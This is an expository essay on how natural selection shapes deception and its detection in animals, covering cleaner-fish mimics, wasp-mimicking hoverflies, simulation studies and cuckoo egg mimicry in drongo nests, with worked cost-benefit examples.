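# How natural selection favours the detection of deception, and the arms race between deceivers and detectors

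## The argument that victims are selected to detect deception

Deception is widespread among living things. Some predators lure prey with false food, some harmless insects carry the colours of poisonous ones, and people lie to one another. Where a deception harms its target, evolutionary biologists expect natural selection (the process by which heritable traits that help their bearers reproduce become more common) to favour targets that can detect it, and they expect deceivers to improve in response. This reasoning depends on harms and frequencies that vary widely between cases, and in some cases the expected defence never appears.

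The bluestreak cleaner wrasse feeds on parasites it picks off other fish, which hold still and pose for it. The false cleanerfish, an unrelated blenny, looks very much like the wrasse and may bite a piece out of the fin of a fish that poses for it. Fujisawa, Sakai and Kuwamura (2020), in *The false cleanerfish relies on aggressive mimicry to bite fish fins*, followed eight of these blennies off Ishigaki Island in southern Japan. Those under seven centimetres long took a median of six bites of fin per half hour, and about half of their attempts succeeded. *Who Resembles Whom?*, a study of look-alike reef fishes, describes fish that pose for the same blenny several times in quick succession, and are attacked each time, before they start to avoid it. Experienced fish learn to tell the blenny from the wrasse, and then keep away from the blenny or attack it.

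Biologists call the blenny the mimic and the wrasse its model. The posing fish is the receiver, the party that responds to the signal. It is also a victim, because when it poses for a blenny it loses tissue that it must regrow, while the blenny gains a meal. If fish differ in how well they tell blenny from wrasse, and their offspring inherit part of the difference, the more discriminating fish lose less fin, have more energy left for growth and eggs, and leave more offspring, so discrimination spreads. When every fish poses for anything striped, a blenny with a slightly wrong stripe eats as well as one with a perfect stripe. Once many fish look closely, the blenny with the wrong stripe goes hungry more often, and selection starts to improve the copy.

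Most of this remains supposition for the cleanerfish. Observers have seen fish learn within their lifetimes, which shows that fish can tell false cleaners from real ones and act on the difference. Observers have also counted bites, but these counts do not measure lost offspring, and they do not show whether fish that live among many false cleaners have evolved a better ability to detect them than fish elsewhere.

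### What counts as deception

Deception, in the broad biological sense, means producing a signal that benefits the sender by leading a receiver to act as if something false were true. It requires no intention, so a blenny can mimic a wrasse without knowing what a wrasse is. A signal here means a trait that evolved because of its effect on receivers, such as the blenny's stripes. A cue is any feature that a receiver can use, whether or not it evolved for that purpose, such as a flaw in the blenny's mimicry.

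Many biologists have also required that the receiver lose by its response. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, argue against this requirement. On their account, a state is deceptive if it has the function of misinforming another organism and succeeds in doing so. A trait's function here is the effect that explains why selection kept it. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping blood explains why animals have hearts. This history distinguishes deception from error. A monkey that gives an alarm call because it wrongly believes a predator is near misinforms its companions, but the call is a mistake rather than deception, because alarm calls exist as a result of having been accurate often enough.

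Their case against the harm requirement uses examples that people readily call deception without knowing whether anyone lost by it. After hurting his hand in a fight, a captive chimpanzee called Yeroen limped only when his rival Nikkie was around. We don't know whether Nikkie lost anything by leaving him alone. A bird that overlooks a twig-like insect loses almost nothing if other insects are plentiful. Humans tell white lies that benefit the listener, and in one experiment a fair number of participants told lies that left them slightly worse off and helped someone else more. Artiga and Paternotte go further and drop the sender's benefit as well, but they found no real case in nature of a deceiver that harms itself or helps its target, so they had to invent their non-human examples. They accept that deception *tends* to benefit the sender and harm the receiver, because traits usually acquire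 functions by helping their bearers and false information usually leads to worse actions. Krstić has since defended their analysis as the best current theory of deception, partly because it covers deceivers that send no signal.

The objection to the harm requirement is convincing. The objection to the benefit requirement is weaker, at least outside human affairs, and an account of how deceivers evolve needs the benefit anyway. It therefore seems best to leave harm out of the definition and establish it case by case. The argument that victims are selected to detect deception still depends on harm. If a receiver loses nothing by responding to a false signal, a receiver that sees through the signal leaves no more offspring than one that does not. If the receiver gains by responding, selection works against detection. Pied babblers, birds of southern Africa, may be such a case. Fledglings associate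 a purring call with food, and adults sometimes give the call without food to draw the fledglings away from a predator. A fledgling that recognised false food calls would be more likely to stay near the predator.

Harm from deception can be hard to find even where it looks obvious. Males of the spider *Pisaura mirabilis* court females with an insect wrapped in silk, but some wrap an empty husk instead. In *Worthless donations* (2011), Albo, Winther and colleagues compared males that offered a fly, males that offered something inedible and males that offered nothing. Twelve of the thirteen males that offered a worthless gift mated, a success rate similar to that of males with real food and far above that of males without a gift. Females responded to worthless gifts by cutting short the insertions during which the male transfers sperm, yet they laid as many eggs and lived as long as females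 that received flies. Each female received only one gift and was also fed regularly, so harm may well show up among hungry females that mate several times. Until someone finds it, the claim that selection favours females who detect empty gifts lacks evidence in this species for its main premise, that such gifts harm the females.

### When detection pays

Harm is necessary but not sufficient, because detection has costs of its own. A simple calculation brings them together. Imagine a receiver that meets a stream of signals, of which a share p, the base rate, comes from deceivers. Accepting a deceptive signal as honest, a missed deception, costs the receiver C. Treating an honest signal as deceptive, a false rejection, costs it H, the benefit that it would otherwise have had. A detector is any mechanism, evolved or designed, that sorts deceptive signals from honest ones. Let it catch a share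 h of the deceptions, wrongly reject a share f of the honest signals, and cost k per signal in upkeep, whether as nerve tissue, time or attention. Compared with a receiver that accepts every signal, a receiver with the detector then gains, per signal,

phC − (1 − p)fH − k.

The first term is the loss avoided by detecting deception, and the second is the loss from rejecting honest signals. If both are measured in expected offspring, and offspring inherit the detector, a positive sum means that detection spreads among receivers that accept every signal.

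This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the condition. Suppose a receiver loses 3 units (C) when it misses a deception and 1 unit (H) when it rejects an honest signal. Its detector catches 80% of deceptions (h), rejects 5% of honest signals (f) and uses 0.1 units per signal to run (k). If one signal in five is deceptive, the detector saves 0.48 units per signal, loses 0.04 on false rejections and uses 0.1 to run, for a net gain of 0.34. If one signal in fifty is deceptive, it saves only 0.048 and loses 0.049 on false rejections. Including the 0.1 used to run the detector, the receiver is about 0.10 units per signal worse off than one that trusts every signal. The detector breaks even when the proportion of deceptive signals is (fH + k)/(hC + fH), or about 6%.

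A receiver can also ignore the signal altogether. It then avoids every deception but loses every honest benefit, for a gain of pC − (1 − p)H over accepting everything. With the same numbers, ignoring the signal does better than detection once more than about 55% of signals are deceptive, so detection is the best of the three policies only when between roughly 6% and 55% are.

| Share of signals that are deceptive | Gain from detecting | Gain from rejecting everything | Likelihood ratio above which rejection pays |
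|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.10 | −0.92 | 16.3 |
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.60 | 3.0 |
| 20% | 0.34 | −0.20 | 1.3 |
| 40% | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 1.32 | 1.40 | 0.2 |

The edges of the band depend on the detector's upkeep and the harm done by a missed deception. A detector with no upkeep would become beneficial at a base rate of about 2%. If a missed deception did 30 units of harm instead of 3, the original detector would become beneficial at about 0.6%. Vigilance against a very rare deceiver can therefore benefit a victim that could lose its life, but may not benefit one that could lose only a scrap of fin.

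The last column of the table comes from relaxing an assumption. The example holds h and f fixed, but many receivers can be more or less suspicious, and a more suspicious receiver catches more deceptions at the price of more false rejections. Consider all the signals that share one particular appearance. Let a deceiver's signal have that appearance with probability d, and an honest sender's with probability g. Out of all signals, a share pd then consists of deceptions with this look and a share (1 − p)g of honest signals with this look. A receiver that rejects the whole group saves pdC and loses (1 − p)gH. Rejection pays when the saving is larger, that is, when

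d/g > (1 − p)H/(pC).

The ratio d/g is how many times as likely the appearance is from a deceiver as from an honest sender. The right-hand side is the best acceptance threshold, the level of suspiciousness at which a receiver should start to reject. Upkeep does not affect the threshold because the receiver incurs it whether it accepts or rejects.

At a base rate of 2%, the receiver in the example should accept a signal even if its look is ten times as likely from a deceiver as from an honest sender. Honest senders are so common that five out of six such signals are still honest. A rare deceiver can therefore prosper with a rather poor copy, and a receiver that falls for it is not necessarily badly adapted. If the copy is flawless, d equals g for every appearance and the receiver cannot tell deceivers from honest senders. It can still ignore the signal altogether, which is the better choice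 once the base rate passes H/(C + H), here 25%. Neither deceivers nor honest senders then get a response.

The amount of deception a victim faces can evidently depend on what else the deceiver has to eat. Fujisawa and colleagues reported that small false cleanerfish took a median of 1.3 bites of fin per half hour off Sesoko Island, where the tubeworms and clams they also eat are plentiful, and six off Ishigaki, where such food is scarce. The kinds of fish they bite were about equally dense at both sites.

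Mökkönen and Lindstedt (2016), in *The evolutionary ecology of deception*, reviewed the literature from the deceiver's side and identified four conditions that make deception more likely to evolve and persist. One is a receiver whose perception leaves much room for misinformation, which keeps h low or f high. Another is the balance of costs and benefits of responding, which C and H represent. The other two are unequal power between the parties and the exploitation of common goods. These have no separate symbols in the formula but can affect the same quantities. A weak receiver may recognise a deception but be unable to do anything about it, and when a whole group shares a loss, C is small for each member. Mökkönen and Lindstedt also conclude that deceptive tactics usually succeed because they are rare. This is frequency-dependent selection, in which a trait's success depends on how common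 it is. The classic example is harmless prey that resemble dangerous prey.

### Why deceivers improve, and why they tend to lead

The same arithmetic applies to the deceiver. If each successful deception brings a benefit G and victims catch a share h of the attempts, the deceiver gains (1 − h)G per attempt on average. A better copy that lowers the share caught from h to h′ adds (h − h′)G. If victims never detect deception, h is already zero and a better copy adds nothing, so on this reasoning good copies evolve because victims discriminate.

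The gain from better forgery also depends on the initial detection rate. Cutting detection from 80% to 60% doubles the deceiver's takings, from 0.2G to 0.4G, while cutting it from 20% to zero raises them by only a quarter, from 0.8G to G. Since selection acts on success relative to competitors, selection for better forgery should be strongest where victims already detect most attempts, provided the better forgery is no harder to produce.

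Stick insects suggest how far such pressure can go. Robert Trivers, an evolutionary biologist, discusses them in *Deceit and Self-Deception* (2011). About three thousand species imitate sticks and some thirty imitate leaves, and the group is at least fifty million years old. A body as thin as a twig has little room inside, and many species have lost one of a pair of organs, leaving the insect with a single ovary or testis. Trivers takes this loss as a sign of powerful selection for successful deception. He infers this from anatomy, without measurements of predators, but it is hard to see how the disguise could be worth losing an organ unless predators kept finding the insects that looked less like sticks.

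In an earlier book chapter, also called *Deceit and Self-Deception* (2010), Trivers observes that detection often brings a sharp reversal of fortune for the deceiver, which intensifies selection to deceive successfully. If a deceiver who fails suffers a penalty L as well as missing the prize, a better forgery gains (h − h′)(G + L). The fish that attack false cleaners impose such a penalty. But if the penalty is so large that hL exceeds (1 − h)G, deception loses on average, and the deceiver does better to stop.

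Trivers argues that deception "always takes the lead in life, while detection of deception plays catch-up". He reasons that a new deception starts out rare and often meets no defence. As it becomes more common, it selects for defences in its victims. These defences eventually halt its spread, and then a new trick gets around them. He links this idea to self-deception in humans, which he regards as a way to hide the signs of a lie.

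This is an argument, not a finding, but the cost-benefit condition gives it some support. While a deception is new, p is close to zero, and a detector with any upkeep or any false rejections loses more than it saves. In the worked example, selection does not favour detection until about 6% of signals are deceptive, and only then does a defence slowly begin to evolve. The lag therefore arises partly because useful mutations take time to appear and partly because detection does not at first benefit the victims. "Always" is too strong, though, because a receiver that already tells species or individuals apart for some other purpose may detect a new deception on its first appearance. Trivers also holds that detection has steadily lost ground over evolutionary time, but the argument does not establish this. Testing it would require measurements of both deception and detection in many lineages.

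### Arms races and the life-dinner principle

*Arms races between and within species* (Dawkins and Krebs, 1979) sets out the general theory. An adaptation in one lineage changes the selection on another, which then evolves a counter-adaptation. If each lineage keeps responding to the other, the result may be a runaway arms race. Most deception of one species by another leads to what Dawkins and Krebs call an asymmetric race, in which the two sides evolve different things. Here, deceivers evolve better copies and victims evolve sharper discrimination. Races within a species, such as that between male spiders that offer empty gifts and the females they court, raise a special difficulty because both sides share a gene pool.

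Dawkins and Krebs also proposed the life-dinner principle, which holds that the side with more to lose is under stronger selection and should tend to adapt faster. A fox that loses a chase misses a meal, but a rabbit that loses one dies. The principle predicts that victims will be good at detecting deception when they could lose their lives or whole broods, and poor at it when they could lose only a little. The false cleanerfish, a blenny, would then have the advantage over its victims, since it could lose a meal while they risk only some fin.

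The principle is plausible, but for decades it received little formal scrutiny. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024) call it a verbal argument and put it into equations in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*. They accept that losing a single encounter is worse for the prey, but question whether this leads to stronger selection on the prey, because prey usually far outnumber predators and an individual rabbit may seldom meet a fox. Dawkins himself later named this effect the rare-enemy principle.

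In their first model, fitness is proportional to lifespan. Each of N<sub>y</sub> predators attacks at rate a, a share s of attacks succeeds, and there are N<sub>x</sub> prey. Prey die from predation at the rate asN<sub>y</sub>/N<sub>x</sub> and from everything else at the rate μ<sub>x</sub>. Predators die from failed hunting at the rate b/(as), where b expresses how sensitive they are to missed meals, and from everything else at the rate μ<sub>y</sub>. Selection is stronger on the prey only if

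b < (as)²(N<sub>y</sub>/N<sub>x</sub>)(μ<sub>y</sub>/μ<sub>x</sub>).

The inequality means that selection is stronger on the prey when predators account for a larger share of prey deaths than failed hunting does of predator deaths. Suppose that prey outnumber predators ten to one, that each predator attacks once per unit of time and succeeds half the time, and that both species die from other causes at a rate of 1. Predators then account for about 5% of prey deaths, and the life-dinner principle is right only if hunger causes less than about 5% of predator deaths. If predation and hunger are the only causes of death, both shares are 100% and selection is equally strong on both species, regardless of how much one missed meal harms a predator. McLean and colleagues conclude that the principle holds only when all else is equal, and that other asymmetries override it surprisingly easily.

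These results come from models that keep population sizes constant and leave out the disadvantages of being fast. McLean and colleagues also cite evidence from food webs, where traits for hunting typically evolve much faster than traits for escaping. That is hard to reconcile with a general rule that prey stay ahead. They suggest that relative numbers also matter in mimicry and parasitism, which is consistent with the formula for detection. The life-dinner principle concerns C, the harm from one missed deception, and the rare-enemy principle concerns p. Selection for detection depends on their product, so victims may be as defenceless against a deadly but very rare deceiver as against a common one that does little harm.

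Dawkins and Krebs list several ways an arms race can end. One lineage may drive the other to extinction. One side may reach its optimum and prevent the other from reaching its own, which may explain why a host that rejects cuckoo eggs still accepts cuckoo chicks. Both may settle at a mutual local optimum, as flowers and bees seem to have done. Or the race may have no stable end and cycle instead. The detection formula shows how a cycle could arise. Good detection makes deception disadvantageous and therefore rare. The detector then does victims more harm than good, so victims without it begin to do better, and deception becomes advantageous again.

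In a second model by McLean and colleagues, the arms race can continue while the gap between the two sides stops changing. Predator and prey each have a running speed, and the faster animal wins. Selection on speed is strongest when the two species are evenly matched, and it weakens on both sides once one pulls ahead, because a slightly faster rabbit gains little if nearly every fox is still much faster. If the same holds for deception, a victim far behind its deceiver gains little from being slightly better at detecting it, and small improvements may never accumulate into a defence.

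## Harmless prey that resemble dangerous prey

In Batesian mimicry, a harmless animal resembles one that is poisonous, foul-tasting or armed, and predators leave it alone as a result. It is named after the naturalist Henry Walter Bates, who published the first theory of mimicry in 1862. Many hoverflies, which cannot sting, have the yellow and black bands of wasps. The hoverfly is the mimic, the wasp is the model, and the receiver is any bird, spider or mantis that might eat either.

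Mimicry harms the predator, which misses a meal. Casey, Massey and Mishra (2020) point out in *How Signaling Games Explain Mimicry at Many Levels* that mimics also harm the model by making its warning less effective. A bird that has eaten a few hoverflies unharmed has reason to try the next banded insect, which may be a wasp.

A bird that hunts insects faces roughly the opposite risks to a fish that poses for a false cleaner. It loses only a small meal if it avoids a hoverfly that looks like a wasp, but it gets stung if it attacks a real wasp. Selection should therefore make birds reluctant to test warning signals, which makes it easier for harmless mimics to deceive them.

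### Why mimics do well when rare

How well a mimic is protected depends on how common it is relative to its model. Suppose a bird gains 1 unit of food from eating a hoverfly and loses S units from attacking a wasp. If a share m of banded insects are hoverflies and the rest are wasps, attacking one brings the bird m − (1 − m)S on average, which is positive only when m exceeds S/(1 + S). To use invented numbers, if a sting loses the bird as much as it would gain from four hoverflies, it should leave all banded insects alone until more than 80% of them are hoverflies. If the model only tastes bad, and attacking it loses the bird half the value of a hoverfly, attacking is worthwhile once mimics make up more than a third. A more harmful model can therefore protect more mimics.

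| Share of banded insects that are mimics | Average gain per attack if the model stings (S = 4) | Average gain per attack if the model tastes bad (S = 0.5) | Chance that a bird's first three attacks all bring food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −3.5 | −0.35 | 0.1% |
| 30% | −2.5 | −0.05 | 3% |
| 50% | −1.5 | 0.25 | 13% |
| 70% | −0.5 | 0.55 | 34% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.85 | 73% |

A young bird does not know what proportion of banded insects are harmless flies that mimic wasps, so it has to learn what banded insects are like by attacking some. When mimics are rare, almost every young bird soon gets stung and then avoids banded insects. The few mimics survive about as well as wasps, leave more offspring than plain flies, and become more common. More young birds then find that the first few banded insects they attack are good to eat, so they keep attacking and kill both mimics and wasps. The mimics'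 advantage over plain flies shrinks, and it may vanish if their bright bands also make them easier to find.

This is frequency-dependent selection, and it can stop mimicry from spreading through a whole species. The review *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms* describes how mimetic and plain forms can coexist if their average success becomes equal before the mimetic form replaces the plain one. The same principle can apply without poison, as when a species gets access to food by resembling a socially dominant one.

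How much mimicry harms the model is less certain. Below the threshold share, a fully informed bird would attack neither insect and the wasps would lose nothing, so the harm comes largely from birds that are still learning or are short of other food. *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry*, a simulation study, points out that predators with plenty of other prey have no need to find out whether a warning is true. Mimics may then do their models little harm.

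When mimics harm their models, the models gain by looking different. Chittka and Osorio (2007) mention a possible arms race in which the model evolves to look less like the mimic, because predators attack noxious prey more readily after meeting similar edible prey. Franks, Ruxton and Sherratt suggest that this pressure could explain why warning colours are conspicuous at all. In their theoretical analysis, unprofitable prey evolve to be distinct from profitable prey. Predators could find it hard to tell a drab poisonous insect from a drab edible one, and a bright colour would distinguish them, at least until a mimic copies it.

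Predators can also stop relying on appearance. According to *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability*, birds may taste prey before deciding whether to eat it when its colours have become an unreliable sign of danger. Copying the stripes of dangerous prey does not give a mimic the same taste. However, tasting dangerous prey exposes the bird to some of its poison.

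### When the race stops

*A sheep in wolf's clothing* (2019) formally analyses this contest for cue-mimicry, in which a deceiver copies a feature that receivers already trust. The narrow waist of an ant is a plausible example of such a cue, since ants presumably did not evolve it to warn anyone. Senders can be honest or copy the cue. Receivers can trust the cue, ignore it and respond to all senders alike, or evolve a way to tell copies from originals. If receivers evolve such a detector, senders may evolve a better copy, and the contest can go through many rounds.

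Whether the arms race continues depends on how much senders gain by deceiving and how much receivers lose by responding to every signal alike. A new form of deception can spread only if it takes less from senders than they gain by deceiving, and a new form of detection only if it takes less from receivers than they would lose by responding indiscriminately. Suppose that senders gain 5 units by deceiving, receivers lose 3 by responding indiscriminately, and on each side the first form takes 1 unit, the second 2, the third 3 and so on. A third form of deception can spread, but a third form of detection would take as much from receivers as it could save them, so the race stops there.

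How much a bird loses by avoiding every banded insect depends on what else it can eat. If plain, edible insects are plentiful, it loses little, so the ability to tell harmless banded insects from dangerous ones would not be worth the time and energy it takes. Looking much more closely can be worthwhile when there is little else to eat.

When further moves would lose more than they gain, the population settles into a mixture of different forms of deception and detection. A simpler game shows why neither side takes over. Suppose a harmless insect uses 1 unit to grow a warning pattern and gains 5 units if the pattern fools a predator. A predator can trust the pattern and lose a meal worth 1 unit whenever the insect is a mimic, or it can use 0.1 units to take a closer look that always reveals the truth. Looking closely is worthwhile only if more than 10% of the insects with the pattern are mimics,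 and mimicry is worthwhile only if fewer than 80% of predators look closely. When mimics exceed 10%, vigilance spreads and mimicry becomes less beneficial. When vigilance exceeds 80%, mimics decline. The two shares can circle around these values or, with some further damping, settle at them.

In this game, doubling the value of a successful deception from 5 units to 10 raises the share of vigilant predators from 80% to 90% but leaves the share of mimics at 10%. Mimics become rarer only if a closer look takes less effort or a missed meal does the predator more harm.

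A mimic can add further resemblances. Zareyan's 2018 thesis, *A sheep in wolf's clothing*, calls a deception deep if it spans many signals and cues. A spider with the outline of an ant deceives less deeply than one that also waves a pair of legs like antennae and walks like an ant. In Zareyan's analysis, deception is deeper when receivers check more signals, when they lose more from their errors, and when the deceiver gains more from success. Deep deceptions are most common where receivers lose a lot from errors and can detect shallow deceptions with little effort.

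### Simulated predators and prey

No one can watch a warning evolve from nothing among real animals, because their predators already have ways of recognising prey. Lehmann, Goldman and colleagues (2014), in *From Cues to Signals*, therefore used Avida, a program in which small pieces of code, treated as organisms, copy themselves with mutations and compete for resources. Each organism began with a genome of 100 instructions, moved at random over a grid and reproduced once it had collected 10 units of food. A mutation could turn an organism into a predator by giving it an instruction to attack others.

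The program made half of all newborn prey poisonous, a quarter safe and a quarter potential mimics. A predator that ate a safe prey or a mimic gained 25% of the food its victim had gathered, while one that ate a poisonous prey lost a fixed share of its own store. Predators at first attacked anything in front of them, but further mutations could restrict their attacks to prey of a particular appearance. Other mutations could change the potential mimics' appearance. Lehmann and colleagues ran 30 populations at each strength of poison, for about 4,200 generations.

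Predators seldom evolved to avoid poisonous prey when the poison removed less than 20% of their store, but nearly always did when it removed more. In response, the mimics changed their appearance without a clear preference for any type at poison levels of 10% and 20%, but clearly favoured the look of poisonous prey at 30% and 40%. Predators kept avoiding that look even though some animals with it were edible.

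Even a weak poison did substantial harm, however. A predator that had stored 9 units of food and then ate a prey with 10% poison had to eat eight more young prey, each worth 1 unit, before it could reproduce. Lehmann and colleagues infer that predators would have benefited from discriminating between prey even at low poison levels, but that selection was too weak for this ability to evolve in the time available.

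The warning survived partly because of how the simulation was designed. It capped each class of prey at 1,000 animals, and the poisonous class stayed near its cap once predators avoided it, so mimics could never make up much more than half of the animals that looked poisonous. In the main runs, predators also could not tell mimics from poisonous prey, so they could only heed the warning or ignore it. The simulation shows that a warning can survive a good deal of deception when the poison is strong, but it does not test whether predators would evolve to detect mimics.

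Casey and colleagues found a less stable outcome. Their simulated predators avoided any prey that looked enough like a reference appearance, which could itself evolve. With only toxic prey, predators and prey quickly converged on a shared warning and kept it. With only edible prey, the prey evolved towards the appearance that predators avoided, and the predators kept changing what they avoided. When both kinds of prey were present, the edible mimics destabilised the shared warning and could make it collapse completely. This is consistent with the Avida result, since the harm done by the dangerous prey and the number of mimics should both affect whether a warning is still worth heeding.

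This kind of chase may also run in cycles. Norrström, Getz and Holmgren (2007), in *Coevolution of exploiter specialization and victim mimicry can be cyclic and saltational*, simulated prey with high, partial or no defence. A point on a square represented each prey's appearance, and each predator was a small neural network that responded to that point. Undefended prey evolved to look more like the well-defended prey, which evolved away from them, while predators learned over generations to make increasingly fine distinctions. The chase ended when the defended prey reached the edge of the square or became trapped between groups of mimics.

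Once the two looked identical, predators gained nothing by discriminating between them, so selection no longer maintained the ability and mutations eroded it. After some hundreds of generations, the predators attacked all prey alike. Eventually a few defended prey happened to acquire a distinct appearance, predators that could recognise it did better, and harmless prey began evolving to resemble the defended prey again. Norrström and colleagues call their simulation a caricature of reality. It confines appearance to a square, and the edges make it easier for mimics to corner a model than in nature, where appearance has many more dimensions. Even so, the populations spent most of their time in the phase where predators discriminate.

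### Why poor copies survive

If predators are under selection to discriminate, poor mimics should disappear or improve, yet Kikuchi and Pfennig observe in *Imperfect Mimicry and the Limits of Natural Selection* that many supposed mimics resemble their models only imprecisely. Some hoverflies are convincing mimics, while others are plainly flies with yellow bands. Poor mimics may not have had time to improve, though Chittka and Osorio note that this is hard to test. Most other explanations concern what predators can see, what they can learn, or what they benefit from noticing.

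In *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025) scanned real flies and wasps, blended the scans by computer and printed the results in colour. This let them make insects that do not exist, such as one three quarters of the way from a hoverfly to a common wasp. They put the printed insects on the lids of small dishes at feeding stations for wild great tits in a wood near Cambridge. Dishes with a printed fly on the lid contained a mealworm, and those with a printed wasp were empty.

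On the first day the birds showed no preference. After three weeks, 88% of the first fifteen dishes they opened at each feeder had flies on them. Taylor and colleagues then added mimics, all with mealworms, along three gradients, each from a different fly to the wasp. The birds opened the dishes with the least wasp-like mimics first. After about ten days they opened every kind of mimic before the wasps, including the 75% wasp mimics, which look more like a wasp to the human eye than any living hoverfly does.

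Poor mimics must therefore survive for some reason other than birds' inability to see their faults. But the experiment made detection easier and more rewarding than it often is in the wild. The printed insects sat still and close together, mimics outnumbered wasps by about seven to five, and a bird that opened an empty dish lost only a moment and was not stung. A wild bird that meets one hoverfly among many wasps has much less reason to look closely. Taylor and colleagues likewise suggest that birds may avoid poor mimics because they lack the motivation, rather than the ability, to tell them from wasps.

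Some invertebrate predators seem to miss the faults in a mimic. Taylor and colleagues gave mantises, jumping spiders and crab spiders a bad experience with the printed wasp, then showed them prints along a gradient from fly to wasp. Mantises treated a half-and-half insect like a wasp, and crab spiders appeared to do the same. Jumping spiders, which have very sharp eyesight, did so only when the insect was 75% wasp. The samples were small, with eight mantises and nine jumping spiders, and the training differed from that of the birds. Even so, a hoverfly whose main predators are mantises would gain little from resembling a wasp more closely.

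Resemblance may matter more in some traits than in others. Taylor and colleagues trained newly hatched chicks to expect food under a fly and none under a wasp, then showed them insects that were fly-like in some respects and wasp-like in others. The chicks attacked every insect, but took a median of 1.28 seconds to attack a wasp and 0.86 seconds to attack a fly. Wasp-like colour delayed them most consistently. Size had some effect, even though the two insects differed by only 2 millimetres in length. Shape and pattern had less. A hoverfly with a wasp's yellow but not its narrow waist may therefore look more like a wasp to a bird than to an entomologist. It is unclear whether a delay of under half a second saves many flies, though it could give a live one time to escape.

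An older idea is that an imperfect mimic is a compromise between several models, and gains something from its resemblance to each. Taylor and colleagues tested this on wild birds, mostly great tits, with the common wasp and a solitary wasp as models. They compared insects halfway between the two wasps in appearance with insects that differed just as much from one wasp, but in the direction away from the other. The intermediate insects were no better protected, as they should have been if resembling two models helped. Protection depended on how closely an insect resembled the more similar model, whether a feeder displayed one model or both. The idea could still hold where different predators have learned to avoid different models, but a study of a single bird population cannot test this.

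The birds also became less choosy over about ten days in that experiment, although they had become more choosy in the earlier one. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the many wasp-like prints made the task hard enough to weaken the birds' motivation. That explanation fits the cost-benefit condition for detection, because a harder task means more errors or more time per meal.

Poor mimics may also survive because predators never gather enough experience to tell them from their models. McLean and Herberstein (2021) tested this explanation in *Mimicry in motion and morphology*, using Australian ants and the spiders and insects that mimic them. They recorded 160 walking paths and the outlines of 304 animals, and used a statistical classifier in place of a predator. A classifier trained on the walking paths of ants, mimics and other arthropods recognised 74% of mimics as prey. One trained without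 mimics, like a predator that has avoided everything ant-like, recognised 56%. For outlines seen from above, leaving mimics out of the training reduced the figure from 99% to 85%.

Predators may never learn to recognise mimics, because they avoid them. A bird that mistakes a spider for an ant does not attack it, and so does not find out that it was wrong. McLean and Herberstein simulated predators that learned only from the prey they attacked. When mimics made up 33% of prey, the predators came to attack over 70% of them. When mimics made up 5%, which is closer to the share of ant mimics McLean had seen in the field, the predators attacked 58%. Rare mimics thus benefit in two ways. The warning they copy is more often true, and predators have fewer chances to learn how mimics differ from the dangerous prey.

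This evidence concerns the information available to a predator, not what any animal learned. Much of the puzzle also remains unexplained, since even the classifier with little information identified 85% of mimics from their outlines seen from above. But the evidence fits the Cambridge results well. The great tits had many mimics to practise on, and a wrong guess did them no harm. A predator that risks a sting or a bite each time it checks will collect far less information, and may do best not to learn to tell mimics from dangerous prey.

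McLean and Herberstein found no support for three other explanations. Poor mimics did not move faster or more constantly than good ones, which would be expected if motion hid their faults. Mimics with a poor shape also did not walk more like ants, which would be expected if a good walk made up for a poor shape, or if producing one good resemblance interfered with producing the other. Only 15 species had measurements of both shape and walking, so the study could have missed a weak relationship.

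Other explanations involve more than the individual predator. In the simulation by Norrström and colleagues, poor mimics could survive because predators had specialised in telling the model from its closest mimics and paid little attention to the rest. Sun and Ke's mathematical study of predators and prey, *Predator decision-making shapes the dynamics and stability of mimicry systems*, found that intermediate resemblance gives stable populations and more mimics. Stability helps explain how such a system lasts, but a mimic that resembles the model slightly more closely might still do better than its neighbours, so something else must keep closer resemblance from spreading.

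Mimics may improve but remain imperfect because the model keeps changing. The best evidence for this comes from birds that lay their eggs in other birds' nests. *Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system* (Dixit, Lund and colleagues, 2023) found that their mimicry stays imperfect even though the mimics evolve rapidly.

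## African cuckoo eggs in drongo nests

A brood parasite is an animal that leaves its young for another animal, the host, to raise. About one in a hundred bird species are brood parasites. Many lay eggs that resemble the host's own, so the host is both the receiver and the model. A host can therefore evolve eggs that are harder to copy as well as sharper discrimination, whereas birds that hunt hoverflies cannot evolve a change in the wasps that hoverflies mimic.

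The African cuckoo's eggs match those of its host, the fork-tailed drongo, almost perfectly on average, but the drongo still seems to detect most of them.

### What a deceived drongo loses

A female African cuckoo takes only seconds at a drongo nest to remove one egg and lay her own in its place. About two weeks later the cuckoo chick hatches, blind and naked, and pushes everything else out of the nest. Attwood, in *Mimicry and Murder in Miombo woodland*, describes watching a hatchling balance a drongo egg on its back and brace its feet against the twigs until the egg went over the edge and fell four metres. The drongos then feed the cuckoo, which grows to twice their size.

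In the detection formula, the loss from a missed deception is therefore all that remains of the drongo's brood and weeks of work. Rejecting the cuckoo egg prevents most of this loss. Attwood, Lund and colleagues (2023) point out in *Aggressive hosts are undeterred by a cuckoo's hawk mimicry* that the cuckoo has already taken an egg by then, so drongos also benefit from driving cuckoos away. Both the life-dinner principle and the formula predict strong selection for detection here if cuckoos are common enough.

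### Rejection, mimicry and signatures

Biologists usually describe the contest between brood parasites and hosts as a series of steps. At first, hosts accept any egg. Parasitism then favours hosts that throw out odd-looking eggs, this rejection favours parasites whose eggs look like the host's, and that mimicry favours hosts whose eggs are hard to mimic.

In experiments published in 1989, Nicholas Davies and Michael Brooke tested the first two moves of the arms race on hosts of the common cuckoo, a close relative of the African cuckoo. They put model eggs into birds' nests and recorded which ones the birds rejected. Davies (1999) reports in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* that most suitable hosts rejected odd eggs, while species that cuckoos cannot use rejected few or none. Some of these unsuitable species nest in holes that a cuckoo cannot enter, and others feed their chicks on seeds,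 which a young cuckoo cannot live on. The contrast suggests that rejection evolved in response to cuckoos and is not common to all birds.

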